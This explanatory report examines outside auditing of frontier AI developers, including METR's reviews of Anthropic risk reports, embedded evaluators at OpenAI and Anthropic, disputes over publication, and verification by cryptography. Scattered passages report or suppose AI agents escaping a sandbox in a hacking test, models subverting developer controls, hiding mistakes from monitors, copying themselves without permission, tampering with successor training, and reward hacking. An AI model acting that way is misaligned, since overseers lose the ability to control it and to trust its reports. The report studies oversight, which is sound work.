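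| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, and staff in several departments | Sloppy testing, cherry-picked results, and rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, and any process or decision | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
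| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, try some attacks, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it, and some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

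AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, read release checklists and decision records, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They might conclude that they reproduced the developer's results and that staff followed the release procedure. If the developer had run the refund test four times and published the best score, AAL-2 auditors would have a good chance of discovering it.

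At AAL-3, auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They could conclude from records of computing power that there was no undisclosed run above an agreed size. AAL-4 adds several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks, and cryptographic records, so that the conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China, and a retailer doesn't need anything like it for refunds.

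A retailer that pays $60,000 a year for a model won't spend $300,000 on auditing it. But a developer with 10,000 business customers could pay for a $1 million audit by charging each of them $100. This shared audit would cover the developer's model, though not the instructions and tools that each customer adds.

The levels mostly measure how much an auditor has to trust the company, and are less informative about whether the tests are good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor with full access to a model still needs to know what to look for. Refund errors are easier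 to audit because people can usually agree on the correct refund.

### When one part misrepresents the whole

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company.

An audit may cover only a developer's best-behaved system. Developers have many models and versions, including research models, customised versions for particular clients and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only ChatGPT in June 2026 could have written an accurate and favourable report while OpenAI's agents were escaping their sandbox in a hacking test.

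The settings may also change after an audit. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, filters, tools and memory, and on how the company routes requests. The Claude faults of August 2025 all arose without any change to the models, so a July audit of the same models would not have described the service customers received in August.

Parts that each work as intended when tested alone can be unsafe in combination. For example, a refund agent may correctly refuse to pay without proof of return but have a tool that lets it update an order's status, while an old program automatically refunds any order marked "returned". A persuasive customer could then get a refund by talking the agent into changing the status. Conversely, strong controls can make a risky model reasonably safe to use.

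A company may protect its product well but its internal systems badly. A thief who copies the model can run it without the filters that an auditor found effective in the public version. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading developers have already had research secrets stolen.

One proposal is to audit the company as a whole, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. This is expensive, and a narrower audit is still useful if its conclusion covers only what was audited. Problems usually start when the company presents a finding about one model on one date as a general badge of approval on its website.

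### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work with Anthropic is the best public record of what auditors can do with confidential evidence. In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low, but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other non-public material. Because METR had both drafts, it could also judge whether the redactions would mislead the public. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

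In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic again shared unredacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophe was very unlikely and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR reviewed versions from February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. Anyone relying on a favourable review therefore needs to check which version it covers. METR's review was also roughly an AAL-1 audit, since it mainly assessed a case that Anthropic had built.

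METR (2026) was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. After drawing on additional non-public material and some it had kept from an earlier review, METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took Anthropic's expected changes into account and reached the same verdict. The conclusion may still be true, but Anthropic's own reviewers had accepted the argument for it.

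Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation as of July 15. METR published two reviews of it, with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and its comments did not change their conclusions. A review like this can find flaws in an argument, but it can't establish whether the evidence is accurate or complete. This review falls short of AAL-1, which includes testing the model.

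For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private report and extensive internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

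Only someone with both versions of the report could notice how they differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

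### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The second August review grew out of a larger project. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, results for released and unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it also saw forecasts for a future model.

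Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates below appear in Brinsa's account and in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

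| Basis for the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and statistical method, which is why the second row is wider. The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

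Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made it harder to explain the public results as a single jump. An auditor with access only to released models would have had a weaker case for lasting acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may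 still have to wait days for the result.

Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's assessment may not settle the question, because it compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Twice the rate in that period could still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

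Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

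Publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying, which is a strong reason for secrecy. But secrecy means readers must rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own team was not unanimous. A second team with the same access could test that judgement without making the evidence public.

### How the forecasts have held up

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

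Parts of AAL-2 arrived roughly on time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI.

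The assessment of Anthropic's research speed came closest to a full AAL-2 audit. It lasted 11 weeks and combined internal records with interviews. But METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it could not reproduce their scores. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Model access and the computing power check are both standard parts of AAL-2, so the forecast looks slightly optimistic.

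An audit at AAL-3 seems unlikely by early 2027, because that level requires authority to examine any system or decision, and Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. Money may be less of an obstacle than access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That could in theory fund about 70 audits at $1 million each, but METR has other plans for the money and qualified auditors are scarce.

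### When developers and auditors want outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, treats outside assessment as a complement to a company's own testing. The Forum says in its guidance on third-party assessments that outsiders are most useful when they bring expertise the developer lacks or can confirm or strengthen an important finding. On this view, a developer might bring in virologists to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but see little point in paying someone to repeat a routine test.

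Brundage and colleagues instead recommend fixed minimums of AAL-1 for the most capable models generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art, whether or not the developer sees a gap in its own expertise. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The Forum's approach makes better use of scarce experts, but it relies on a developer recognising that it needs help. Anthropic evidently thought its February report supported its conclusion until METR disagreed. Leaving the choice to an internal body doesn't necessarily solve this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The case for a fixed minimum is even stronger for developers that have never volunteered for outside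 review, because nobody outside knows what a reviewer would find.

For ordinary reliability, a case-by-case approach is easier to defend. The retailer can run its own tests of the refund agent, so an outside audit adds most by checking what the retailer can't, such as whether the developer picked its best run to report.

### Models that change faster than audits

An audit may be out of date before anyone reads it. METR published its second review of the August risk report on November 5, 113 days after the date the report described, which is about the estimated gap between major models. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, an 11-week audit now spans as much progress as 22 weeks did before.

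Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Like Gomez and colleagues, who studied internal audits, they want each subject audited on its own schedule. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor settings and live behaviour automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filters, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of these conditions changed.

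With automatic expiry, the retailer would at least know when to stop relying on a finding, but there is no consensus yet on which changes are large enough to trigger it. Customers would rarely have a valid certificate if every small update cancelled it, but a certificate cancelled only by a new model would have stayed valid throughout the faults of August 2025.

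## On what terms outside evaluators work inside developers

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems or staff. Because they are present when things change, they can help keep an audit up to date. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in several of them, on terms that vary considerably.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Notable term |
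|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic | How the newest models hold up under attack, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team |
| Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls | Limits on publishing what employees say |
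| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | OpenAI | Training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results about models that only OpenAI uses |

None of these evaluators will measure how often a refund agent pays the wrong amount. Transluce's work is probably the most relevant to a retailer, because it covers OpenAI's tests for deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly, as a refund agent would if it closed complaints without paying anyone).

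### What the companies promised in September

Developers began to commit publicly to embedding outside evaluators in September 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack came to light. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12.

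Reuters reports that Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them a few days later.

On September 22, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that would give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, and would let developers request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if the finding is an attack that still works, but less sense if the finding is that staff ignored an alert, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. A good contract would allow delays only for findings that are dangerous to publish.

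### Access to systems and staff

Anthropic has come closer to its promise. On October 15, it announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access, and said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that six METR staff can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. They also have company hardware and a place to work.

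Six weeks earlier, METR (2026) had much less to work with when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Evaluators in that position can ask good questions, but they are unlikely to discover problems the developer doesn't mention.

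OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and review selected alignment tests, many transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

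Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting OpenAI's controls, whether tests can provoke models to try, whether models have tried during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records.

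METR's planned work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, training that rewards a model for good results. METR can decide what to look for within that run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

Mowshowitz welcomes all this but concludes it falls short of what Altman pledged. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment involving broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details.

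Outside evaluators can still do good work with limited access, and they may learn more from four months on one question than from a quick look at everything. But they can only find problems in what the developer allows them to examine.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships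 with assessors.

Evaluators' access to messages could matter a lot. Advice like the on-call team's in June, that OpenAI didn't need to stop its hacking test, may exist only in a chat, and an evaluator who sees only finished reports would miss it.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test because the team was behind schedule. Before publishing this, Apollo would have to get OpenAI to confirm it or find evidence of it in the records itself. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

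This rule makes Apollo less likely to publish an employee's mistake as fact. It may also discourage employees from speaking, since Apollo might ask management to confirm anything they say. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October probably made employees more reluctant to speak.

### Who picks the people

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution because they will handle OpenAI's secrets, but a developer could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. If evaluators published how many of their proposed staff a developer had rejected, readers would at least know when to ask for an explanation.

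The talks that Reuters described covered two further restrictions: developers' employees might observe evaluators as they work, and people embedded at one developer might not be allowed to work at another at the same time. An observer would make a frank interview almost impossible. The limit on working at two developers is easier to justify, because it reduces the risk of leaks without affecting what an evaluator can see, but it would be expensive for METR, which would need separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before taking a job that could create a conflict.

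### The dispute over publication

Reuters' sources said that until at least October 5, both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, despite their promises in September. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies.

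Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

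One of METR's reviews does not fit Anthropic's reply well. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over about a year, yet it still had the right to veto the one that Jurkovic and colleagues published on October 20, 2026. METR expected different terms in future. Even an unused veto can affect a report, because evaluators may soften a draft that they think the company would block.

According to the headline of the Japanese report, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement. Faculty is presumably one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic can approve. If so, Anthropic has the most control over Faculty, the evaluator it pays.

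Developers can also remove passages without blocking a report. For its study of the pace of Anthropic's research, METR had to let Anthropic redact anything non-public. But METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing parts. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

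Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model nearly always rests on something confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is therefore the more useful protection.

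Changes in wording are even harder for readers to detect. For the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand of the agents' logs. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The investigators said that, apart from the exclusions they had marked, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Companies often catch mistakes when they comment on a draft, but a change of emphasis can alter what a reader remembers. Publishing the company's comments alongside the report would let readers judge the changes for themselves.

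Cotra objects more broadly to relying on evaluators' verdicts. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards if people have to depend on opaque judgement. Other researchers can improve on METR's methods only if they can see what METR measured.

### Results from models that only the developer uses

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, but its agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models.

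Some of the most serious problems can occur before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

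Suppose Transluce found in January that an unreleased model often hid its mistakes from OpenAI's monitors. Transluce could tell OpenAI and its board's Safety and Security Committee. A retailer would hear nothing from Transluce, even if OpenAI were already using the model to write the software that runs the retailer's agent.

OpenAI has some reason for the ban. Results from an unreleased model could show competitors how far OpenAI has progressed, and OpenAI might fix any fault the evaluators found before customers used the model. But METR has shown that evaluators can publish useful findings about internal models. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR published its conclusions and said that the companies had redacted nothing important to them, except where the report noted otherwise. METR's estimate of Anthropic's research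 speed also drew on unreleased models.

Under Transluce's terms, METR probably couldn't have published either piece of work in the same form. A less restrictive contract could delay publication of such results by a few months, or let the evaluator report how often a model misbehaved without describing what else it can do.

### Refused requests and appeals

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

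Suppose Transluce asks OpenAI for the records of 40 training runs, receives 30, and finds no sign of cheating in them. If its report also says that OpenAI refused to share the other ten, readers know that as many as a quarter of the runs could have had the problem, whereas a report that mentioned only the 30 clean runs would reassure them. Buyers may also take a public refusal as a bad sign, which gives OpenAI more reason to share the records or explain why it won't.

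Disclosure is limited because Transluce can't ask for records it doesn't know exist. An evaluator that hopes for a second, larger assessment might also avoid requests it expects the company to dislike.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also get the complete, unredacted findings. This could be one of the most valuable terms in the agreement, because the committee can delay a major release if it learns of a problem. But the committee is still part of OpenAI, and no outside arbitrator settles disputes.

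Transluce's published terms also don't oblige OpenAI to act on what Transluce finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. That would at least make it obvious when a company goes ahead after an evaluator has disproved one of its claims.

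### Who pays, and what else they depend on

Anthropic announced on September 18 that Accenture would embed evaluators inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other customer.

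The payments probably don't make Accenture as a whole dependent on Anthropic. Even if Accenture received the full billion dollars over five years, that would be $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But Faculty is much smaller, and the people who run it may care a great deal about keeping the contract.

As a customer, Accenture has good reason to want faults found, since its own programmers rely on Claude. But a damning report could embarrass Accenture for adopting Claude so widely, and might damage the relationship with Anthropic that it needs for support and good prices.

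On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluation organisations should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture probably cannot meet that condition. Anthropic's own criteria for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but Accenture's programmers presumably depend on Claude to some extent.

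Goodfire may have a different conflict, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much assurance. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that it values its independence.

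Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was also unpaid. But non-profits like these can lose access, and METR couldn't do most of its work without developers' cooperation.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom have desks at the research centre where METR works. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify auditors with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave.

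METR publicly rejected one of Anthropic's arguments in May and criticised the company's public report in November, which is some evidence against the first objection. The last objection still applies, because Anthropic could decline to invite METR back.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These critics may suspect the evaluators of exaggerating the dangers, whereas Gyges fears that METR will be too easy on Anthropic. Both concerns would be less serious if a developer used evaluators with different backgrounds, especially if those evaluators published their disagreements.

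Pooled funding would make evaluators less likely to lose income for writing a harsh report. Suppose six developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund, and the fund's managers chose an evaluator for each developer. An evaluator that criticised one developer could still get work at the other five. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators as well as fund them. The developers would have to stay out of its decisions, or they could jointly favour lenient evaluators. Funding alone wouldn't give evaluators access to a developer's files, so an agreement or a law would also have to guarantee that access.

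### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers matters such as conflicts of interest, but an evaluator could meet it and still design a poor test. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare arrangements without having to interpret each contract.

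The Forum's open letter goes further than current practice, as a comparison with the terms that Transluce published makes clear.

| What the letter asks for | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | No payment, and editorial control subject to redactions and the ban on results from internal-only models |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four organisations, each with its own subject |
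| Open methods, direct contact with the board, and time-limited redaction for specific reasons | Transluce can go to a board committee, but OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | None listed |
| The access of a highly privileged employee | Selected models and documents |

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns them, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. It is lenient about family and friends, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

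Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a comic example. A man co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there.

The Forum could close several of these gaps fairly easily, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and to wait a year after leaving a developer. Bak-Coleman also raises the problem that an evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back. No disclosure rule can fix this, so someone other than the company would have to decide which evaluators return.

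### The White House accord

In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House in which they agreed to bring in independent auditors or evaluators. They also agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough power, and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

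The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies.

- By December 31, 2026, each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor, and announced a timetable for technical safety controls.
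- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the auditor deadline with the evaluators they already have. The deadline could matter more to Nvidia, SpaceX and the others if they have no comparable arrangement. But the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could sign a contract on December 30 and still have no report a year later.

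The published deadlines also don't specify what the auditor must examine, what access it gets, which standard it applies or whether the public sees the result. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. One company could give its auditor the access METR has at Anthropic, another could pay a consultancy to read its policies, and both could say they had kept their commitment. A retailer whose supplier claims to have "an external auditor" should ask what the contract covers and when the first public report is due.

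### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would have the government license outside bodies, called verification organisations, to check developers' safety claims. Freedman and Hadfield have argued for licensed verifiers, and California has already created a framework for independent assessors.

Licensing could discourage evaluators from being too lenient, because the government could withdraw their licences for careless work. At present, an evaluator mostly risks losing access for being too strict. Licensing would help less if developers could choose freely among licensed evaluators, because they could pick whichever asked the fewest questions. Having the regulator assign evaluators would prevent this, as would making it difficult for developers to replace them.

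The bill hasn't become law, and its prospects look poor. Duball wrote at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but until then embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have only the rights the two companies agree to give them.

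## Checking a claim without seeing the confidential material

Embedded evaluators see only what a developer allows, and everyone else has to trust the evaluators' judgement. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust by letting an outsider check a specific claim, such as "this model got 480 of these 500 refund questions right", while the developer keeps its model secret. AAL-4, the most demanding level of audit, would depend on tools like these.

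| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A secret file, such as a test set | A short code that the owner publishes | That the owner used this file in the test |
| Protected hardware | An encrypted model and an encrypted test | A score signed by the chip | The chip's maker and the software on the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret model and a test | A score and a proof of the arithmetic | The proof software, and that customers get the same model |
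| Statistical test | Replies from the service and from a reference copy | The chance of seeing such a large difference if the models were the same | The reference copy |

### Commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. If a developer publishes the hash of its 500 refund questions on June 1 and swaps in easier ones on June 10, an auditor who later receives the questions can detect the swap by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the published one.

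A plain hash doesn't hide a short secret. If the developer hashed only its pass mark, an outsider could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveal both later.

The developer can also reveal part of a committed file. It hashes each question separately, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, which it publishes. To prove that a question belongs to the set, it shows the question and about nine hashes that link it to the published one. Once that hash is published, a retailer could pick 25 questions at random, and the developer couldn't replace them with better ones.

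*MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics test for language models, already uses published hashes as commitments. One SHA-256 hash fixes 1,200 hidden test items, and other hashes fix the wording and the marking software. If the items leak, its creators can generate new ones from a new secret key.

A commitment doesn't prove that anyone ran the test. *TRUCE* (2024) warns that the owner of a test could show an auditor a good set of questions but test the models on a poor one. To rule this out, the owner must also prove which set it used, and protected hardware is a fairly simple way to do that.

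### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read what is inside. The chip uses a secret key built into the hardware to produce an attestation, which is a signed description of the software it has loaded.

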